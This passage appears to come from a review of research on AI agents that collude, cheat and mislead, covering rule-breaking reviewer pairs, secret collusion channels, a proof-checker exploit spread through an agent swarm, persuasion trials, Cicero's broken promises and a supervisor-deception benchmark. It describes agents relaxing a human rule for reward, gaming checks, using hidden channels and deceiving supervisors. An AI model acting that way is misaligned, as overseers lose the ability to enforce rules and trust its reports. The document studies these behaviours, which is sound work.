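Each run lasts ten episodes. In every episode, two agents named Alice and Bob each do a task of their own, such as deciding whether a piece of code contains a bug, and a log records every tool they use. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's answer. The rule allows Alice to accept only after receiving Bob's complete log, with nothing shortened or summarised. A log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but Bob can send only five messages of 200 characters each. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the rule requires both agents to reject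 every time.

After each episode, the agents learn their reward and whether each verdict matched the facts. Each agent writes a private note, which stays in its memory with the rest of the record.

Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept. Across ten models, 93.6% of runs contained at least one collusive episode. The share of episodes that were collusive varied much more, from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash (both Google models) on ten of the task sequences.

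### What the rule costs the agents

An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is right and nothing if it is wrong. It earns another 10 if the partner's verdict on the agent's work is right, but the agent's own verdict doesn't affect this. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). An agent that keeps the rule by rejecting the work therefore earns 10(2p − 1) fewer points on average than one that accepts it.

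| Chance that the partner's work is correct | Accepting earns | Rejecting earns | Cost of keeping the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 87% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.8 |

In the rerun by Luo and colleagues, agents did 87% of their tasks correctly, so following the rule meant 7.4 fewer points per verdict. Counting both verdicts, each agent earned an average of 2.6 points per episode if both followed the rule and 17.4 if both accepted.

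Unlike the two water sellers, these agents have no bargain to enforce. Alice gains by accepting Bob's work even if Bob keeps rejecting hers, and her acceptance usually earns Bob points too.

The calculation also implies that better agents have more reason to break the rule. The published results partly fit this. The five models that solved more than 88% of their tasks colluded in 68 to 83% of episodes, while only one of the other five exceeded 56%. But the incentive can't explain most of the variation, because it ranged only from 6.4 points a verdict for the least accurate model to 8.3 for the most accurate, a small difference compared with the range in collusion rates. Gemma 4 31B solved 86% of its tasks but mostly kept the rule.

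### How the agents come to accept

Shi and colleagues found that agents start colluding either by agreeing to it openly or when an agent privately relaxes the rule. As an example of open agreement, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), a single-author follow-up preprint, describes a Gemini agent that pointed out that full logs wouldn't fit and proposed that both agents accept conclusions that seemed reasonable. Only 9 of the 45 collusive pairs that Cahyono studied began with an open agreement.

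Agents often relaxed the rule in their private notes before they first accepted without the log. In the published records for the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B, 98 of 100 agents did so. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 64% of the time after writing such a note, but only 11% of the time after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, these rates were 97% and 0%.

These notes may not cause the agents to change their verdicts. An agent that has just learned its rejection was "wrong" might both write the note and change its verdict because of that feedback. The feedback does seem to have a strong effect. In the rerun with Qwen3.6-27B, the agents accepted without a log after an average of two such corrections, and all of them had done so by the sixth episode.

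Memory lets these corrections build up. Luo and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues reduced collusion by limiting how much of the earlier interaction the agents could see. Cahyono's later tests measured the effect of removing memory.

### Collusion, or common sense about a bad rule?

There are good arguments in the agents' defense. Under the rule, they could never approve correct work, and almost nine-tenths of the work was correct. A human reviewer might decide that a summary was good enough or ask a manager to change the rule, but the agents had no tool for contacting a person. They also didn't necessarily hide what they were doing. When Cahyono had an auditor ask OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, they never falsely said yes in 60 answers, even though their partner lost 10 points when they answered honestly.

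However, the agents could always obey the rule by rejecting. Their instructions told them to maximise reward *while complying* with the rule, so they weren't permitted to break it for more reward. Cahyono also ran three models without any reward, for 150 episodes each, and found no collusive episodes. These models interpreted the rule strictly then, so the reward seems to have changed their interpretation.

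Luo and colleagues also ran a version where the log could fit. Qwen3.6-27B still failed to deliver a complete log for 37% of verdicts, by a check that ignored formatting, and the reviewing agent accepted in almost all of those cases. Some of these logs may have been nearly complete, but the agents were still relaxing a rule they could have satisfied.

A person would also have learned almost nothing from the approvals about which answers to trust. When the log couldn't fit, the Qwen agents accepted 72.5% of the work they reviewed, and 10.5% of all their verdicts were approvals of wrong work. About 14% of the approved work was therefore wrong, compared with 13% of all the work.

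Pairs that openly agree to ignore the rule are colluding in the ordinary sense, since they cooperate to break a human's rule. The word fits less well when both agents relax the rule privately, because each would gain from doing so even if the other didn't. The 93.6% figure is therefore best read as the share of runs in which both agents broke the rule in the same episode, whether or not they agreed to.

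### What happens after collusion has formed

Cahyono tested what keeps the behaviour going, using code-checking tasks and three models. He saved 15 histories per model when both agents had accepted in the same episode for the second time. He then resumed each history several times, changing one thing each time, and followed it for three to five more episodes. The table gives the share of those episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

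| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
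| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Stopping the reward had little effect on two of the models, although the notice also said that the rule was unchanged. GPT-6-Luna declined to 56%, but not consistently across histories.

The penalty results are harder to explain by incentives. With 10 points off for each acceptance without the log, accepting earns 10p − 10 on average, while rejecting earns 10(1 − p), which is at least as much for any p. The agents could therefore have earned more by returning to the rule, but most of them didn't. Four episodes of unexplained losses may have been too few for them to work this out. That explanation is weaker for agents that received a message identifying the breach, and DeepSeek and Gemini still colluded in more than 80% of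 episodes in that case.

Replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended joint acceptance only if the reward had stopped. Even then, the agent that kept its memory still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, in the order of the table, while the new agent always rejected. An agent that accepted only as part of a bargain would have no reason to continue with a partner that always rejected, so the remaining agent seems to have learned to treat summaries as enough evidence, whoever its partner was.

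If the reward continued, the newcomer also learned to collude. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for pairs of new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded so quickly that having an experienced agent made no difference. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model from its partner.

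Wiping both memories ended collusion when there was no reward to restart it. Removing one part of the memory had uneven effects:

| Removed from both agents, no reward | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

Private notes may help collusion start, but the agents rarely needed them to keep colluding. In a small trial with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only the last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. With full memory, they kept colluding at a rate of 72% for ten episodes.

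Cahyono also repaired the channel by telling agents that complete logs could now be sent, and gave Alice faulty work to review. Agents that had been colluding accepted the work in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never accepted it. This shows that the agents would read a log and act on it, but not that they would have insisted on a complete one, because the complete logs arrived.

Cahyono considers the initial relaxation a reasonable adaptation and sees its persistence as the problem. That seems mostly right. An agent may have learned that summaries are usually accurate, and ending the reward wouldn't make them less accurate. But the person who set the rule had asked for more than that, and had just repeated the rule.

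The results also come from pairs selected because they had colluded quickly, so slower pairs might stop colluding more easily. Results also varied by task. On database searches, telling five GPT-6-Luna pairs that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes (4%), compared with 56% on code.

### Accepting a secret advantage

Shi and colleagues' agents gradually start breaking a rule over several episodes. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) instead examines whether an agent will accept a means of collusion as soon as someone offers it.

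The experiments used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that the cards match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples but must also clean a shared river so that more apples grow. One player is offered a private message channel or a set of secret hints to share with a partner it chooses. The standard offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Both players are free to refuse, and the tool works only if both accept.

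Ten of twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time when the offer was openly unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. When a neutral offer left out the unfairness but kept the private access, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. Some models denied a recorded acceptance when only their public report was visible.

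An agent that accepts a neutrally worded offer may not have realised that the offer is unfair, so its acceptance is weaker evidence of willingness to collude than accepting the standard offer. But it does show that a refusal can depend on the label, which matters because someone who wanted two agents to collude would be unlikely to call the tool unfair.

Acceptance fell to between 0 and 16% for nearly all the larger models when the wording of the offer raised ethical concerns. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints when instructed to maximise survival and points, but only 14% of the time without that instruction. It always accepted the channel in both cases.

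In tests with four small models, Zeng and Rudzicz found that the tools changed how the agents played. In Liar's Bar, colluders with a private channel cut their rate of challenges from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Almost three-quarters of their private messages contained a pact not to challenge each other.

No human rule forbade the tools, however, and the standard offer came from the game's designer, so an agent could reasonably see it as part of the game. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the reference to the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell to 52%, but eight of the ten models that had accepted the standard offer still took it at least 96% of the time. The other players were also AI agents, so these results measure willingness to gain unfairly in a game, not harm to people.

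### A private channel with no instruction to misuse it

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts agents on a team where everyone is supposed to work for the best joint result. The agents schedule meetings, divide up software tasks, or move patients and supplies between hospitals. In the main test, two agents get a channel that their teammates can't see. These two agents' instructions don't mention collusion.

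Nakamura and colleagues measured how far the pair and its teammates each fell short of their best available results, both with and without the channel. A separate language model scored the messages for signs of collusion. They ran the experiment with nineteen models, and also with an explicit instruction to maximise the pair's own reward.

| Models, out of 19 | No instruction to collude | Instruction to favour the pair |
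|---|---|---|
| Pair gained relative to its teammates | 11 | 15 |
| Collusion score for messages rose by at least 1 point out of 5 | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude when given a secret channel, but the count of 11 is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect and each model's result was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of 19 would rise about a third of the time. By the same reasoning, a count of 15 or more would occur about 1% of the time, so the evidence that the instruction had an effect is much stronger.

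A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate. In one example without the instruction, an agent told its partner which task it was taking and suggested avoiding duplicates. That is useful teamwork, even if it puts the pair ahead of the other agents. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't fully separate the effects of secrecy and extra communication. Without the instruction, the channel had less effect on the team's overall result.

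Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose actions that didn't carry out the plan. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". It can happen because the agents coordinate badly, or because none of their possible actions would help. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their secret aims more reliably than pairs of department agents, which had fewer possible actions. So an agent that fails to carry out a collusive plan hasn't necessarily abandoned it.

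In other cases, a pair gained an advantage while its messages looked innocent. Across models, the judge's score was slightly lower where the pair gained more, though the relationship was weak. Counting only suspicious conversations would give a very different collusion rate from counting only results.

### Cheating and objecting in a group of 100

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment in which some agents broke a rule and others objected. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical problems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents had a public message board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a channel for complaints. Their instructions said that proofs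 must be genuine and that the system would reject attempts to get around the checks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*

Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports that the agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one agent found that it could redefine mathematical symbols inside its submission, turning a hard problem into a trivial one whose proof the checker would still accept. The system automatically added accepted proofs to the library, so other agents could read and copy the trick. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the trick spread in 27 minutes.

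Infobae breaks down the agents' behaviour as follows:

| Behaviour | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Used the trick deliberately | 9 |
| Resisted at first, then used it | 5 |
| Refused to use it; reported as whistleblowers | 24 |
| Did not notice it | 62 |

Whistleblowers thus outnumbered cheaters 24 to 14. Some whistleblowers checked suspicious proofs, warned other agents, filed complaints and suggested repairs. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* adds that some staged boycotts, and that all this happened without human intervention. But Infobae reports that the 24 refused to use the trick and *in some cases* tried to report those who did, so fewer than 24 may have actively reported cheating.

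The five agents that gave in did so after seeing others progress faster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) offers more controlled evidence that an example can have this effect. After seeing a successful cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with no record of earlier cheating, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. As in Cahyono's experiment, the behaviour passed on much more through the full conversation than through notes.

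All 100 agents in the DeepMind experiment used the same model, yet those that noticed the trick made different choices. This is encouraging for a bank that has copies of one model review its software. But 62 of the agents didn't notice the trick, and a single run isn't enough to tell how often a group would split this way.

The objections also didn't stop the trick from spreading, which shows that a report helps only if someone acts on it. The honest agents may also have been acting partly out of self-interest, since they were competing for a shrinking supply of unsolved problems and could gain by exposing a rival's false proof. Alice and Bob had the opposite incentive because each usually earned more when the other accepted its work. They also had no one to report to.

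## Experiments in which AI systems persuade, make promises to and mislead people

AI agents dealt mostly with one another in the experiments on markets and shared tasks. An AI system must be able to change a person's beliefs to mislead her, and researchers have measured this ability in trials with tens of thousands of people. Persuasion isn't deceptive when someone learns from good evidence and changes her mind, but the same ability would do harm if an AI system argued for something false.

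### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who are unusually good at persuading others. The preprint, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. Persuasion was measured by how much further their agreement moved than that of participants who chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

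The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all had instructions to persuade by giving information. They faced several groups of people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved agreement | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
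| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI still moved agreement by about 13 points, compared with 8 for the debaters.

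For the coaching, 43 debaters spent another eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then made about half as many factual claims again per conversation, but became only 1 point more persuasive, which could be chance. (The coached debaters' gap of 4.1 points comes from their own experiment, while the other rows pool three experiments. Measured within a single experiment, the debaters' gap before coaching was 6.0 points.)

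*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers earlier research, found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people, but the results varied a great deal between studies. Interactive conversations were more persuasive than single messages, other things being equal. The preprint used conversations and newer models, so the two findings are compatible. The preprint's result is strong evidence about current AI systems in typed conversations between strangers, but weaker evidence about canvassers at the door, whose experience probably comes mostly from talking rather than typing.

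In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, giving away part of a small bonus is a much easier decision than agreeing to a monthly payment.

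Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's politics for long, but these experiments didn't test the effect of talking to the same assistant every week.

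### Speed, information and accuracy

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. These AIs were as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

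Slowing the AI also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This suggests that AI persuades better than people do because it offers more facts, or at least more statements that look like facts. Participants were randomly assigned to the slowed AI, so its results are good evidence that speed and length matter. The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker, because groups that made more claims also differed in other ways.

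The chat software may also have limited the human persuaders. It blocked pasting, to keep out AI-generated text, and didn't let them start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could probably narrow the gap.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier trials of what makes one AI system more persuasive than another, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average. This small effect is surprising if persuasion depends on knowing what the listener already believes, although a model can also learn this by asking during the conversation.

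Instructions had a larger effect. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them to give facts, and the moral appeals did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive.

Further training also helped. In one method, a model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The small model could run on a laptop, so a group that wanted to mislead people wouldn't need access to the most advanced systems.

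More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The table compares changes in persuasion with changes in the share of accurate claims. A model with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

| What changed | Persuasion, points | Accurate claims, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
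| Choosing the reply predicted to be most persuasive (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information (one open model) | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive, and false claims were neither more nor less persuasive than true ones. Training that rewards only persuasion therefore doesn't discourage false claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

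In the 2026 preprint, participants' feeling that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

### Arguing for false answers

Two sets of trials come closer to deception, because the AI was told to argue for false claims. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person paid for successful persuasion. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

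| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly, so Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, twice as much as the human persuaders' did. Claude's honest arguments also raised accuracy more than the humans' did. With equal numbers of honest and false arguments, participants would get about 69% right with Claude and 70% with a human, no better than working alone.

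A recommendation was as likely to be wrong as right, so on its own it carried no information. Theory would suggest that a rational listener would ignore it and, on average, do no better or worse. The participants, who knew only that their partner's input might not be helpful, had the same average result even though they were influenced by the advice, because their gains from honest advice happened to cancel out their losses from false advice.

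Participants became more careful with practice. At first they followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about 1 point with each question. After participants had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed it 61% of the time, down from 73%. They followed human persuaders as often as before in the same situation. This caution depends on recognising a false argument, which is easier with a trivia question than with a claim that takes years to test.

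DeepSeek v3, however, was no more persuasive overall than the human persuaders, though it was better at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that very confident wording, such as "completely" and "totally", helped the models. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation on their own conversations and found that it didn't account for AI's advantage.

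The other trials were about conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model with permission to lie then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to a web-based fact check.

OpenAI's standard GPT-4o agreed to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. It raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it (12.9 points). In a similar experiment using a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, participants rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it.

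When GPT-4o was also told to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims in favour of the theory fell from 23% to 6%. Belief in the theory still rose, but only by 4.6 points. Some of that rise may come from the remaining false claims. The rest would come from misleading people with true statements, as the prosecutor does when he chooses which tests to run. The same instruction hardly weakened arguments against the theories. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

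The effect was also reversible. After the experiment with weakened safeguards, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. Few real victims would get a correction this quick and complete.

In all of these trials, the researchers chose what the AI argued for. The results therefore show what an AI system can do when instructed, but not whether an agent would pressure someone in pursuit of its own goal, as one appears to have done to a software maintainer in 2026.

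### Promises in Diplomacy

An AI system that plays a game against people has its own goal, at least within the game. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War. Players negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. The rules don't enforce agreements, so players can break their promises, and the others find out only when the moves are revealed.

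Cicero had separate parts for planning and for writing messages. The planning part predicted what the other players would do, based on the board and the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's moves. It also worked out moves that would suit both Cicero and the player it was writing to. A language model then wrote a message based on those moves, and filters removed messages that made no sense or didn't fit the plan. This design was meant to make Cicero's proposals match the moves it planned to make.

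Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game. Meta's researchers said they had trained it to be largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to.

Park and colleagues, whose definition of deception doesn't require intent, disputed this in 2024 after reading the published games. In one, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone entered the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. In another game, it attacked a player it had agreed not to attack.

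Cicero's design may partly explain its broken promises. An honest promise has to be sincere when made and then kept. Cicero's messages followed its plan at the time of writing, but it made a new plan as the situation changed, and its earlier promises didn't bind the new plan. That could explain why it broke the non-aggression agreement, but it doesn't explain the promise to England well, because Cicero had already arranged the invasion with Germany when it made that promise.

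Players of Diplomacy expect lies, and the rules allow them, so breaking a promise in the game doesn't wrong anyone the way breaking a promise to a customer would. The more useful lesson is that Cicero's developers designed it to be honest, and it still sometimes misled people.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of Cicero's games with people, points to its moves rather than manipulation as the reason it won most of them. Cicero still had trouble keeping its messages consistent with its actions and using talk to persuade, deceive and negotiate. A high score in a game that involves talking therefore doesn't show that a system is good at talking.

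Newer systems separate planning from talking less clearly, because a single language model does both. In 2025 the media company Every had 18 general-purpose models, none specially trained for Diplomacy, play the game against one another. According to Every, OpenAI's o3 was the most successful deceiver. It persuaded Claude Opus 4 to join a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the game didn't allow, then eliminated Claude and won. But o3 deceived other models rather than people, and a few games chosen because they make a good story can't show how often a model lies.

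### Promises written as code

A Diplomacy player can't check whether a rival intends to keep a promise. But if players submit programs that everyone can read, as in the theory of program equilibrium, each can see what the others will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write such programs and revise them over repeated games.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes how a language model can act as an approximate interpreter, reading another agent's program and estimating what it will do. Unlike FairBot, the model doesn't need a proof about the other program. This makes conditional cooperation much easier to set up, but the estimate can be wrong.

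Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that some programs cooperated, some simply maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive. Readable code makes deception harder to hide, but a program can still deceive a player who has read it. Suppose a water seller's program begins with a comment that it matches its rival's price, and the next twenty lines do so, but a calculation further down makes it charge $2.50 on certain days. A reader who trusts the comment or skims the calculation will expect it to match the rival's $3.00.

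These were simple games between models, and everyone could be sure that the visible code was the code that ran.

### Misleading a supervisor over a long project

An agent that works on a project for weeks has more chances to cover up a mistake than one in a quiz or board game, and more reason to if later work builds on the mistake. In *LH-Deception* (LH stands for "long-horizon"), Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated such a project with three AI systems.

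The performer acts as a consultant to a start-up and completes 14 tasks, from studying the market to planning a launch. About half the tasks include an event that adds pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they get a report within two weeks. The supervisor, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, reviews each attempt and can ask for up to two more. It also keeps a score from −1 to 1 for how much it trusts the performer. At the end, an auditor, GPT-5, reads the whole record and flags deceptive responses.

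Eleven models took the performer's role, 20 times each. These seven cover the full range:

| Performer | Responses flagged as deceptive | Supervisor's average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34% | −0.21 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 79% | −0.90 |

Most of the flagged responses contained made-up information, and fewer left out or obscured something important. In one run, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its documents properly, but the model kept citing them incorrectly while claiming to have "internalized" the requirement.

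More pressure seemed to increase deception, at least for DeepSeek V3.1, whose rate rose from 21% at the lowest level to 48% at the highest. GPT-4o's rate rose from 46% to 65%, then fell to 51% at the highest level, where it often responded with a statement about being honest. The margins of error for GPT-4o are too wide to tell whether the drop is real.

Some deception was visible only across several steps. For four of the models, Xu and colleagues also had the auditor judge single steps without seeing the rest of the record. Reading the whole record raised the share of flagged responses by 7 percentage points on average, and by nearly 13 for GPT-4o.

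It is less certain that all of this was deception. The auditor had instructions to flag a response only if the performer plausibly meant to mislead for advantage. But because the events reward deception, Xu and colleagues count any false statement connected with an event as strategic rather than as an honest mistake. Language models also invent facts when nothing is at stake, so a supposed motive doesn't show that a particular error was deliberate.

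Models that needed more attempts to satisfy the supervisor had higher deception rates. They may have lied to hide poor work, or they may just have made more errors that looked like lies. Three human experts who labelled 155 of the responses mostly agreed with the auditor (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This shows that people reading the same record would usually reach the same verdict, but neither they nor the auditor could see the performer's intentions, and the auditor never read the performer's chain of thought.

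The rates also depend on the scenario. When three of the models planned a series of activities instead of advising a start-up, their rates rose to between 56% and 89%, though their ranking stayed the same.

Trust scores were generally lower for models with more flagged responses, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that deception erodes trust. But some of the match between the supervisor's and the auditor's judgements comes from a shared instruction. Both were told to treat outside information as deception if the performer presented it as coming from the client's files.

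In one exception, the auditor flagged o3 about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4, but the supervisor trusted o3 more and was more satisfied with its work. A performer whose reports look good may therefore be able to mislead its supervisor while keeping the supervisor's trust.

No person was misled in this experiment, so it is unknown whether it could do the same to a human manager. GPT-5-mini processes every word of every report but has only the information in the simulation. A human manager might skim the report and miss an invented figure, or might phone the client and quickly discover it.

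## Evidence from deployed pricing systems

Petrol stations, online shops and landlords have used pricing software for years, so researchers can also look for collusion in the prices real customers paid. But they usually can't see the software, and may have to infer from prices who uses it.

Software could weaken competition and raise prices in at least three ways. Pricing programs may learn to collude tacitly, as Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers appeared to do. Competing sellers may license software from one vendor, which collects their private data and recommends prices to all of them. Or a seller may use a simple rule that reacts quickly to a rival's price, without any learning or private data.

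When one seller can react quickly to another's price, both sellers' prices can rise. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains that a slower seller has little reason to cut its price if a faster rival will immediately undercut it. The slower seller therefore keeps its price high, and the faster one charges a little less, but still more than the competitive price.

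This effect can be strong in the standard market from the simulations. Suppose B's software always charges 5 cents less than A, and A knows this. A then earns most by charging about $1.94, so B charges $1.89. Both prices are close to the monopoly price of $1.92 and far above the competitive price of $1.47. A earns about $31 a round and B about $36, compared with $22 each under competition. If A cut its price to $1.47, B would drop to $1.42 and A would earn $20.

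The mechanisms should leave somewhat different traces in the data:

| Mechanism | Can one seller's software raise prices by itself? | Must rivals use the same vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tacit collusion | Usually not | No |
| Shared vendor with pooled data | No | Yes |
| Fast reaction to a slower rival | Yes | No |

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations, for which pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany's price-disclosure rules gave the researchers detailed price records and also let pricing programs track every rival's prices.

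Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the study's authors, describe how the team inferred it from four features of each station's prices:

- how many times a day the price changed
- how quickly it responded to rivals' changes
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

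For each feature, the team found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the timing of the software's arrival.

This method finds stations that started pricing differently, whatever the reason. It can't distinguish a program that learns from a simple matching rule, because either could make a station change its prices more often and respond faster.

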